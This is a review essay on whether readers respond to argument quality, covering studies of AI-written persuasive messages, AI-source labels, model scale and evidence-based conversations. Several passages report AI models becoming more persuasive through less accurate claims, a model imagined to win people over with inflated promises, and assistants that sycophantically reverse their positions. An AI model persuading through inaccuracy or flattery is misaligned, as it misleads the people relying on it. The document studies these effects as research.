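In the main experiment, students who read the better evidence did not rate the consequences as more likely. Their average rating was 2.63 out of 5, compared with 2.89 for students who read the poorer evidence. Either the good evidence was no better or the students did not notice that it was. Twenty people in a preliminary study had seen the difference when they compared the strong and weak arguments side by side, but students reading the article could not make that comparison.

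Hustinx and colleagues then gave the same eight texts to another 120 first-year students, who stopped after each argument to rate how desirable and how likely its consequence was. This time, the better evidence raised the likelihood ratings from 2.55 to 2.91, so the students could tell good support from bad when they had to stop and rate each consequence.

However, readers perceived only a small difference in likelihood. Replacing one student's testimony with a large study, and improving the other two arguments in similar ways, raised perceived likelihood by 0.36 points, while changing the consequences raised perceived desirability by 2.11 points. Unlike the equal cuts in the speed-limit example, these changes differed greatly in size, so even a reader who weighed both components exactly as the formula prescribes would have responded more to the change in consequences.

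Readers, then, probably go wrong when they estimate likelihood from the evidence. There is little sign that they form an estimate and then disregard it. Telling readers to care more about probability would not make them harder to mislead if they never noticed that the grades rose in the same year as the tutorials began.

Later research fits this account reasonably well. *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences* (Schellens, Hoeken and Šorm, 2014) cites several studies in which people judging arguments were more sensitive to desirability than to likelihood. Yet people without training do have standards for evidence. When Schellens, Šorm and colleagues asked them why one argument was stronger than another, they drew on criteria from informal logic. Earlier work by Hoeken, discussed in the 2006 article, suggests that readers distinguish strong arguments from weak ones when the arguments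 appear on their own, but often fail to when other information surrounds them. A chatbot's answer usually surrounds each piece of evidence with several paragraphs of fluent prose.

### When a large difference comes from an attractive promise

A strong–weak difference may therefore show only that readers prefer good outcomes to bad ones. If an exam would raise salaries, that is a reason to want it, and a student who prefers it to an exam that would lengthen lectures is, in one respect, responding to reasons. But she might still prefer it after learning that there is no evidence it would raise salaries.

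That leaves her vulnerable to anyone willing to make big promises. A campaigner can easily change "less tyre noise" to "no child on your street will ever be hurt again", whereas better evidence takes work to find and may not exist. A language model trained to be persuasive could learn to do the same, and its messages might persuade more people even though the evidence was no stronger.

People also argue about whether a consequence is desirable, so desirability is not purely a matter of taste. In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens had 235 people rate 30 claims that a consequence was desirable, each supported by an analogy, an authority or a further consequence. An experimenter who wants to vary only the evidence that a consequence is likely must also hold the support for its desirability constant.

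### Building AI messages with one component changed

The same design would work with messages that a language model writes. For the speed limit, a researcher could cross two outcomes with two levels of evidence. Good evidence might be a comparison of forty streets that adopted the limit with forty similar streets that did not, and poor evidence the impression of one resident. Both outcomes should be at least mildly desirable, to avoid the reversal that complicates the 2006 results. With the invented values from earlier, the formula predicts these contributions to attitude:

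| | Good evidence (L = 0.9) | Poor evidence (L = 0.3) | Effect of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer serious injuries (D = 3) | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Less tyre noise (D = 1) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Because the formula multiplies the two components, evidence should matter three times as much for injuries as for noise. This prediction is more demanding than a simple advantage for the strong message. A reader who ignores evidence would show a difference between the rows but none between the columns. A reader who just likes messages with numbers might prefer the forty-street message by the same margin in both rows.

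Critical questions can help produce the poor evidence. The researcher takes a good message, picks one critical question that it answers well, and has the model rewrite the message so that the answer is bad. The model could introduce a rival cause, as the Nijmegen researchers did with the tutorials, by adding that the city installed speed bumps in the same month. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) includes prompts for part of this job. In the first, a language model receives an argument's scheme with a template of critical questions and writes specific questions for that argument. The second has the model select the three that matter most. The researcher would still need to check that the flaw is real and that the rewritten message supports the same limit.

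A model that rewrites an argument to insert a flaw may also make the text longer or less confident. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) deals with a similar problem by having a language model rephrase arguments to evoke stronger or weaker emotions while preserving their meaning, then comparing how convincing the versions are. The study also checks whether the emotion changed as intended. An equivalent check for the speed limit arguments would ask separate readers about likelihood and desirability straight after each argument, as in the second part of the Dutch experiment. Changing the evidence should change only the likelihood ratings.

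It would also help to measure both beliefs in the main experiment. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach. In one part of that work, 76 people reported their belief in a proposition and in several related claims before and after a conversation with a language model. For example, someone discussing whether social media make people stupid might also rate whether short videos reduce attention spans. With ratings like these, a researcher could see whether a message about the speed limit changed what people expected to happen or only how much they cared about it.

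Without such measures, the two are hard to separate. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) notes that a persuader can change what people know or what they value. In its experiment with people's real values, OpenAI's o3 outperformed human persuaders. The experiment allowed both kinds of change, so either could explain the model's success.

No experiment appears to have independently varied the likelihood and desirability of consequences in AI-written messages. The closest is probably *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), which showed 304 people AI responses that varied in detail and confidence. Detailed responses had more citations, facts and statistics, while words like "might" or "clearly" conveyed the level of confidence. Beliefs changed most with detailed responses in a moderately confident tone. Readers evidently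 responded to something in the supporting material, but more material is not necessarily better support, since a detailed response could contain ten irrelevant statistics. The study did not vary how desirable any outcome was, and many of its questions, such as where the 2016 Olympics took place, did not involve an outcome that readers could want or not want.

Evidence may be most likely to make a difference when the belief is factual. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI arguing against conspiracy theories was much less persuasive when its instructions ruled out evidence. Whether a conspiracy happened is a question about likelihood alone, with no promised benefits to distract the reader. The speed limit and the exam are policies, which people can support because they like the promised benefits.

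## Workplace emails and chatbots: argument strength crossed with AI involvement

The method of the exam studies can also test whether people examine arguments less when they believe an AI wrote or edited them. Researchers tell half the readers that an AI was involved and calculate the strong–weak difference separately for each half.

If the AI label only makes people like a message less, it should lower the persuasion scores of strong and weak messages by about the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged. If the label makes people less critical, they will miss more of the weak message's flaws, and the difference should shrink. If it makes them more careful, the difference should grow. The label's average effect on persuasion therefore doesn't show whether people are examining the arguments.

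### Emails "edited by ChatGPT"

Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025) made this comparison with workplace emails in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, presented at the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference. They recruited 308 full-time employees of knowledge-based organisations in Britain, the United States and Canada. They analysed responses from 232, after excluding people who left answers blank, failed attention checks or were certain of their answer at the start.

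Each participant read four email exchanges set in a fictional London marketing agency, in which "Employee X" asks "Employee Y" for advice. For about half the participants, Y's emails ended with "(Edited by ChatGPT)". People had written all the emails, and pilot readers were generally unsure whether a human or an AI had written them.

As in the 1981 exam experiment, strong emails cited statistics or other data and weak ones relied on personal opinion. Strength here means perceived strength, because strong arguments had to average above 70 out of 100 in a pilot with 70 people, and weak ones below 30. Karabelnicoff and Madsen also made Y either reliable or unreliable. They defined reliability as a combination of trustworthiness (Y was helpful) and expertise (Y was knowledgeable). Because they varied the two together, the results cannot separate their effects.

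Before and after reading each exchange, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely X was to follow Y's advice. Belief change is the second rating minus the first. It was 18.7 percentage points higher for strong arguments than for weak ones, and 20.9 points higher for reliable colleagues than for unreliable ones. It was also 7.2 points higher for emails without the ChatGPT label than for emails with it.

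The label had no detectable effect on the strong–weak difference (p = 0.50). The reported statistics imply that the difference changed by about 2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points. The label may still have reduced scrutiny modestly, but it did not remove most of the advantage of strong arguments.

Karabelnicoff and Madsen also compared the ratings with a Bayesian model, which specifies how a rational person would revise a belief:

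odds after reading = odds before reading × (probability of the message if the claim is true ÷ probability of the message if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, or odds of 2 to 3. If a message arguing for the claim is three times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or about 67%. If the message is half as probable when the claim is true, the odds fall to 1 to 3, or 25%. A poor argument from an unreliable colleague can lower belief in this way, because someone with a better argument would presumably have used it.

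The model's predictions accounted for about 86% of the variation in final ratings, with or without the label. Participants seem to have combined argument strength and reliability much as the model predicts. But the values for strength came from the pilot readers' ratings, so the close fit is not evidence that people could recognise good evidence.

A bigger problem is that participants predicted what X would do and never said whether they would take the advice themselves. The 18.7 points therefore measure beliefs about what persuades other people, and someone can expect a colleague to accept an argument that she herself finds unconvincing.

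The design also made poor arguments easy to spot. Each participant saw strong and weak emails, and a reader can tell at a glance whether an email contains figures. In the Dutch exam research, people recognised poor evidence when they compared it directly with good evidence but not when they read an ordinary article. Even if a label made people read less carefully, they could still notice that one email has data and another has only an opinion. "Edited by ChatGPT" also suggests that the reasons are still Y's, so the result may not apply to arguments that people think an AI came up with.

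### Stories and statistics under an AI label

The email experiment followed one that Madsen and other colleagues presented at the same conference a year earlier. Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write arguments of about 100 words on imaginary subjects in health, finance and politics, so that nobody would already have an opinion about them. One health argument told the story of Maria, a teacher whose stomach trouble kept her off work until she took a drug called Celunova. Another used statistics to argue for the drug. In a pilot, readers generally rated the statistical arguments as stronger.

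The 199 British participants read a dialogue in which Diane shows Robert one of these arguments, then rated how likely he was to take the drug, Celunova. The argument's supposed source was an AI, an AI trained on medical data, an average UK citizen or a medical doctor. The average rating was 56 out of 100 for the ordinary AI, 57 for the medically trained AI, 71 for the citizen and 77 for the doctor. Participants apparently expected Robert to trust an average citizen more than a medically trained AI.

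They still expected him to prefer statistics when the source was an AI. With the ordinary AI label, the health statistics scored 73.7 and Maria's story 47.9. The source did not detectably change the advantage of statistics for health or finance, but it did for politics (p = 0.013), where statistics had a clear advantage only when the source was a specialised AI (74.3 against 46.9). Less scrutiny of AI would produce the opposite pattern. However, this result was exploratory and came from one topic out of three, with only about 25 people in each condition.

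### Readers' own beliefs

Kim (2025) asked people about their own beliefs in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, a doctoral experiment at the University of Missouri. In the study, 1,162 people read an article predicting near-daily flooding in Miami Beach by the end of the century, and a control group of 273 read about Nobel laureates. The byline on the flooding article was either ChatGPT or "Dr. James Preston", a climate scientist and journalist.

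One version of the article explained the science, including why water expands as it warms and how tide gauges and satellites measure the sea. The other cited authorities such as NASA and quoted scientists. Both reached the same conclusion. On a seven-point scale, people who read either version accepted the prediction 0.81 points more than the control group. Explaining the science raised acceptance by 0.20 points more than citing authorities, or about 3 percentage points.

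Kim found no significant interaction between the evidence and the byline (p = 0.27), but explaining the science added an estimated 0.30 points or so under Preston's name and about 0.11 under ChatGPT's. Less scrutiny of AI-written evidence would produce this pattern. The gap has a standard error of 0.17, however, so the byline may have made no difference or may have eliminated the benefit of the explanation. Reliably detecting a gap this large would take about six times as many readers.

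The authority version is not a weak argument either. The agreement of NASA and thousands of climate scientists is a good reason to believe a prediction about sea levels, at least for someone who trusts them. Kim had measured trust in scientists beforehand, and the explanation added 0.31 points among people with low trust and nothing among people with high trust. Those who distrusted experts needed to see the evidence, while the others could reasonably take the experts' word for it. An experimenter who labelled the authority version "weak" would have misread this pattern as a partial failure to respond to reasons.

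The ChatGPT byline did not significantly reduce acceptance overall (a drop of 0.11 points, p = 0.20). *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), which asked people about their own agreement with policy proposals, also found no penalty. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, published in Tech Policy Press, reported a study in which an AI label neither helped nor hindered persuasion. The large penalties in the two conference experiments come from predictions about X and Robert, so people may expect others to discount AI advice more than they do themselves.

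### Fallacies with a human label

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest effect of a source label on the strong–weak difference. The researchers asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation or a slippery slope. The strong–weak distinction is normative here, because expert annotators had validated the fallacy labels in the dataset. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers told different groups different things about the source.

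| Stated source | Sound comments (1–5) | Fallacious comments (1–5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The gap in scores between sound and fallacious comments was three times as large under the AI label as under the human one. Sound comments scored about the same under both labels, so almost all of the change came from people rating fallacious comments more leniently when they attributed them mainly to a human. Those participants also finished about three minutes sooner, which is consistent with less careful reading.

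Labelling a comment as human-written made readers less sensitive to argument strength than they were with no label. The AI label did not make them more sensitive. This is a little puzzling, since many people would presumably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled news comment. They may no longer assume that, or the explicit human label may have encouraged them to be charitable.

These results are evidence against the idea that people generally stop checking arguments from an AI. But Nahar and colleagues told participants that the study was about errors in reasoning, then asked them to rate the logic of each comment. People who can find a slippery slope when asked to look for one may not look for it when a chatbot is advising them. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed, or require the sound and fallacious comments to argue for the same position.

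### Arguing back less against an AI

In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes studies he published with S. Jung on how people respond when they think they are talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to persuade the person of the opposite view.

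People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that they saw little point in arguing with something they didn't think they could persuade. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said that it has no real opinions or that its position is hard-coded.

If people raise fewer objections to an AI, the strong–weak difference should shrink, because weak arguments normally provoke more objections and so have more to gain. For example, strong arguments might move people 10 points and weak ones 2 points when attributed to a human, but 12 and 8 points when attributed to an AI. Both kinds of argument would be more persuasive coming from the AI, but the difference between them would fall from 8 points to 4.

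Tomaino's studies cannot confirm this because they did not compare good arguments with poor ones. They show that people were more persuaded when they believed their partner was an AI, which could happen whether the difference in persuasiveness between good and poor arguments shrank, stayed the same or grew.

The effect on strong and weak arguments depends on which objections disappear. Someone who exercises in the morning might reply that the study her partner mentions had only twelve participants, or that she has always been a morning person and isn't going to change. The first reply depends on the quality of the evidence, but she could give the second to any argument. If people who believe they are talking to an AI drop mainly replies like the second, strong and weak arguments would gain about equally. Strong ones might even gain more, because people who are less busy defending their habits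 can pay more attention to the evidence.

The increase in persuasion may also depend on whom the AI is compared with. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI that argued against it using facts. Their beliefs weakened by similar amounts whether the researchers described the AI as an AI tool or as a human expert. Tomaino compared the AI with a fellow participant, and people may be more willing to argue with a peer about exercise than with an expert about evidence.

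To test the prediction, researchers could repeat the exercise conversations and instruct the model to argue for the same position with everyone, using sound evidence with some people and flawed evidence with others. They would count objections that identify a planted flaw separately from those that merely defend the person's original view. If believing that the partner is an AI reduces objections to planted flaws and also shrinks the difference in persuasion between sound and flawed evidence, people are examining the arguments less.

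## Twenty-four language models writing to the same brief

The experiments with emails and news comments relied on people to sort strong arguments from weak ones. Another approach avoids this step by giving language models of different sizes the same brief. Larger models tend to do better on many tasks, so they may also write better arguments. If they do, and if readers respond to reasons, messages from larger models should be more persuasive.

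For the speed limit, a researcher could ask twenty models, from tiny to huge, for 200 words in favour of 30 km/h. The conclusion would stay the same and only the model would change. A larger model may give better reasons, but it may also write more fluently, follow instructions better or sound more confident. If its messages persuade more people, that is evidence about reasons only if its reasons were also better.

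### The 2024 experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported an experiment with this design in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024). They were testing whether AI would keep getting more persuasive as models grew, not whether readers respond to reasons. The figures below come from the version published in 2025, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

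The researchers used 22 openly available models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They trained them all to follow instructions with the same 10,000 examples, so that differences in this stage of training would not be mistaken for effects of size. They also included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the leading models of the time. Their sizes were unknown, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each and checked that other assumptions gave similar results.

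Each of the 24 models wrote three messages for each of ten American policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, for a total of 720 messages. The prompts asked for a persuasive argument of about 200 words and gave no advice on how to persuade. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part. Most read one AI message about one of the positions, a fifth read nothing, and a small group read a message by a human writer. All participants then rated their support for the position on a 0–100 scale.

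A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, raised support by 5.77 percentage points compared with reading nothing. The effect increased by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size. Multiplying a model's size by ten adds about 2.30 to that logarithm, so the gain from a tenfold increase is

1.26 × 2.30 ≈ 2.9 percentage points.

On this estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters is 2.9 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion, and gaining another 2.9 points requires 700 billion. The gains among the largest models may be even smaller, because a curve that levels off fitted the data slightly better in an exploratory analysis. Under that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude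 3 Opus or GPT-4-Turbo.

### Arguments and non-arguments

If model size is a fair stand-in for argument quality, the 2.9-point difference is one between strong and weak arguments, and readers were responding to better reasons. To find out what larger models did differently, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the messages' length, vocabulary range, readability, and moral and emotional language. None of these significantly predicted how persuasive a model was.

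Their score for "task completion" did. A message earned one point for mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar, one for being about the assigned issue, and one for arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4's scores matched theirs 96% of the time, so the researchers had it score the whole set.

According to the fitted curve, models that averaged 2 points or less did not persuade anyone, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had perfect scores. After the researchers adjusted for task completion, the effect of model size on persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

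A message can score three points out of three with a weak argument. The speed-limit message about stopping distances would get full marks, but so would the one about signmakers and front gardens. A message that loses points might break down into repeated phrases, drift into a discussion of parking or defend the 50 km/h limit. Such a message doesn't make even a weak argument for the lower limit. Differences in model size may therefore have determined whether readers received an argument at all, and had little effect on how good the argument was.

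A strict strong–weak test must also hold the position fixed. All 24 models had the same brief, but a model that ignores it and argues the opposite side changes the position. If small models did this more often, their average effect would fall even if their reasons were excellent.

The task-completion result is not conclusive, though. The researchers had not preplanned the analysis, and they could not randomly assign size or coherence to models. A model that often writes garbled text probably also gives worse reasons when it stays on topic, so its task-completion score may partly reflect unmeasured argument quality. Size and task completion also rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate with only 24 models. The 2024 preprint concluded that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, while the published version calls it only a potential mediator.

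Suppose model size makes no difference to how persuasive coherent messages are. The larger models may have given no better reasons, in which case the result does not show whether readers respond to better reasons. Or they may have given better reasons that readers did not respond to, which would be evidence against reason-responsive persuasion. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because nobody rated the reasons.

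### How much the messages varied

The published analysis also estimates how much the persuasive effect varied between messages, issues and models. It reports each kind of variation as a standard deviation, a measure of how far effects typically lie from their average, and allows for the error in measuring each message's effect.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
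| Individual messages | 3.42 | 2.86 to 3.98 |
| Policy issues | 2.32 | 1.21 to 4.41 |
| Models, after allowing for size | 0.98 | 0.11 to 1.77 |

The figure for models means that models of the same size had similar average effects, not that all 24 were about equally persuasive. The slope for size alone implies a gap of roughly 10 points between the smallest model and the largest. Individual messages differed much more than the averages of same-size models did. If the effects follow a bell curve, two messages by the same model on the same issue would differ by nearly 4 points on average, more than the gain from a tenfold increase in size.

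Some of that variation may have little to do with reasons. A small model, for example, can write one coherent message and one garbled one. The analysis also has no separate term for models that did unusually well on particular issues, so the figure for messages includes that effect.

Even so, the choice of reasons could plausibly explain the rest. One message for abolishing the electoral college might explain that candidates have little reason to campaign in states they are certain to win or lose. Another, from the same model, might repeat that democracy matters. Both would count as fully completing the task, and averaging them into a single score for the model would hide the difference. If readers do respond to reasons, these differences between messages could provide the evidence, even if persuasion barely rises with model size.

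The variation in persuasiveness is not itself evidence that the messages persuaded through reasons, because a more persuasive message may have had a better reason or just a better opening sentence. Calling the most persuasive of the 720 messages "strong" would repeat the circularity of the exam studies.

### Conversations and newer models

The same research group later measured the effect of scale in conversations, where the AI can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured scale by training compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training. They also separated the models by post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds to users.

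| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Post-trained by the researchers, all in the same way | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Post-trained by their developers | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

These slopes can't be compared directly with the 2.9 points from the earlier experiment, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. The smallest model was also about seven times larger than the smallest one in 2024. If fewer of the models failed at the basic task, that could help explain the shallower slopes.

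Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, scale did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same scale differed in persuasiveness by 3.50 points, more than twice the estimated gain from ten times the compute. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower in the more persuasive version.

Accuracy did improve with scale among the models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. This is some evidence that larger models write better arguments by a standard other than persuasiveness. But a claim can be accurate without supporting the conclusion. For example, a city may have 400 kilometres of residential streets, but that is no reason to lower the speed limit on them.

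Research from 2026 tested more capable models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and on university tuition for illegal immigrants. The models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability are making AI substantially more persuasive.

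That may well be true, but their ranking of the models does not follow capability closely. They note that Grok 4 scored 50.7%, about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3, on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. In the second, it raised the share of people on its side of the minimum-wage question by 10.7 points, compared with 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

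Instructions could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20.4 points when prompted only to persuade, and by 11.0 when prompted to rely on information. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies, such as citing sources or appealing to moral values, but none of the ratings measured whether the reasons were good.

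The same model can also be more or less persuasive depending on the length and speed of its messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters. When the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slow as a human's, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and it no longer outperformed debaters who had practised against it. People also rated the strength of its arguments about 12 points lower on a 0–100 scale. A capable model may therefore persuade more people partly because it writes more in the time available, and people may rate its arguments as stronger partly for the same reason.

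### When the audience is another model

In two other 2026 studies, the target of persuasion was a language model. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), three models argued with 13 AI assistants in Brazilian Portuguese. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable persuader, reversed 71.0% of the positions the assistants already held, and Sabiazinho-4, the weakest, reversed 58.6%. When the assistant started out neutral, the figures were 83.6% and 77.3%.

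Nogueira and colleagues infer that changing a held position depends on argument quality, and that quality rises with capability, but they did not rate the arguments. The capability gap was 12.4 points for held positions and 6.3 for neutral ones. Each percentage is based on 110 to 200 conversations, so the difference between those gaps could easily be chance. The assistants were also very easily persuaded. On 79% of its 38 topics, a typical assistant ended up endorsing whichever side the simulated user argued.

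Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found no simple relationship between a model's size and its success at changing another model's vote. A model with 36 billion parameters succeeded 91.7% of the time, and Kimi K2, with a trillion, 71.4%. The report also summarises an earlier experiment in which more capable models were more persuasive to human participants. That result is more relevant here, because a model may change its answer when its training rewarded agreeing with users, which makes the change weak evidence of how people respond to reasons.

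### What a rating of the messages would have to show

Model size can count as a manipulation of argument quality only once someone has shown that larger models gave better reasons. The 2024 messages are a convenient place to start because the researchers published all 720. Raters with some training in argumentation could judge the normative quality of each message without knowing which model wrote it or how many people it persuaded. Fact-checkers could assess accuracy separately. A language model could do some of the scoring, as GPT-4 did for task completion, if its scores matched those of the human raters.

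The ratings would have to rise with model size among messages that had full marks for task completion. Otherwise, the rise might only reflect garbled text from small models. The rise would also have to remain when raters compared messages of similar length and fluency, since good writing can make an ordinary reason look better than it is. And it could not come entirely from larger models promising more desirable consequences without better evidence for them.

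If larger models did give better reasons, the next step would be to estimate how much of their persuasive advantage those reasons explain. In simplified form:

gain from size = (improvement in quality × persuasive effect of quality) + everything else that changes with size

Suppose that raters score quality from 0 to 10, that a tenfold increase in model size raises the average score by half a point, and that each extra point makes a message 2 percentage points more persuasive. (These ratings are invented.) Better reasons would then account for 0.5 × 2 = 1 point of the 2.9-point gain, and fluency, coherence and other differences for the other 1.9. If quality did not rise with size, it would account for none of the gain, even if readers responded strongly to reasons.

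The hard part is estimating how much the quality of an argument affects its persuasiveness. Large and small models differ in other ways too, so it is better to compare messages that one model wrote about the same issue. The 2024 experiment has only three such messages per model and issue, but a researcher could easily generate fifty. She would then not need models of different sizes, because she could use the ratings to identify the messages with better reasons.

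## AI conversations with more, less or no evidence

A researcher can tell a model how much evidence to use, rather than rating its messages afterwards. The model and the conclusion stay the same, and participants are randomly assigned to a version. Large experiments have done roughly this with live conversations, and evidence generally made the AI more persuasive. It is less clear whether people responded to what the evidence showed or to how much of it there was.

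### Conspiracy theories and a ban on evidence

In *Just the Facts*, each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model restated the theory in a sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 then argued against the theory, and the participant rated the same sentence again. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,290 Americans who had rated their theory at 50 or higher to one of eight versions of this procedure.

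| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI argued with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The AI had instructions to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants thought of the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Open aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
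| General statement | The rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants rated the theory before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
| No evidence | The AI had to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence made a reliable difference, reducing the AI's effect by about 7 points (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4) after the researchers adjusted for initial belief. The other comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so some of the other changes may have had small effects.

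An earlier version of *Just the Facts* reported a null effect for the AI without evidence. The November 2026 version reports that conspiracy ratings fell by 3.8 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 6.3. This result comes from the first experiment, which had no control group. In the second experiment, the control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, and their conspiracy ratings fell by 1.4 points. If ratings drifted by the same amount in the first experiment, the AI without evidence lowered them by only 2 or 3 points, and perhaps not at all.

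This is probably the closest thing to a strong–weak test in research on AI conversations. The AI said the theory was false in every version, even when it was not allowed to explain why. If people had deferred to the AI's verdict, or softened their views because it listened patiently, the ban on explaining should have made little difference.

But this experiment compared reasons with almost none, so it lacked the comparison between good and poor reasons that a strict test needs. In a version with poor evidence, the AI might argue against the theory that NASA staged the moon landings by mentioning that an engineer's nephew remembers his uncle being very proud. If that had also lowered belief by about 11 points, people would have been responding to the presence of evidence and ignoring its quality.

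The ban also changed other things the AI said. GPT-4o rated the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, which the researchers grouped into five. Compared with the baseline, messages under the ban scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on factual and reasoned rebuttal and 0.8 lower on citing sources and experts. They scored 1.8 higher on stories and metaphors and 0.6 higher on empathy and the harm that conspiracy beliefs do. Some of the 7 points may therefore come from the stories, which people who have just set out their evidence may not want to hear.

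Tone is another possible explanation. David Rand, one of the researchers, told The Wall Street Journal about unpublished experiments in which a condescending AI was somewhat less effective than a neutral one, though only when people knew it was an AI. An AI that insists a theory is false and never says why could easily seem condescending. It also cannot answer questions. If a believer asked how burning jet fuel could bring down a steel tower, the baseline AI would explain that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts, while the AI under the ban would give no explanation.

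These side effects probably don't account for the whole difference. People who thought they were in a debate changed their minds as much as anyone else, so a friendly atmosphere doesn't seem necessary. The effect also persisted when the AI only informed people. Still, a version with poor evidence would have been a better comparison, because the AI could have kept the same tone and answered every question.

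### Eight instructions and the number of claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the 2025 study of 19 models, varied the amount of evidence less drastically. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, in which the models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

For each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each told it to use one strategy: provide facts and evidence, tell stories, point out that similar people agreed, appeal to the person's moral values, draw out the person's views before arguing, or borrow techniques from parliamentary debates. The last described all these strategies and let the model choose.

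The instruction to provide information worked best, moving attitudes by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. The next best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.37 points, and the instructions about moral values and drawing people out did worse than the basic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues then measured information density by having GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, by 0.30 percentage points per extra claim. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be very weak or almost perfect. The interval is so wide partly because the calculation compares averages for eight instructions, and a single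 instruction that is high on both measures can account for much of the correlation.

The figure of 0.30 has a much narrower interval (0.23 to 0.38). But the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, so the figure is not the effect of adding one claim to a conversation. For example, a model that spends several turns asking about someone's views makes fewer claims, but it may also persuade less because the questions remind people why they disagree.

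Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the information instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the AI send that reply. In the openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

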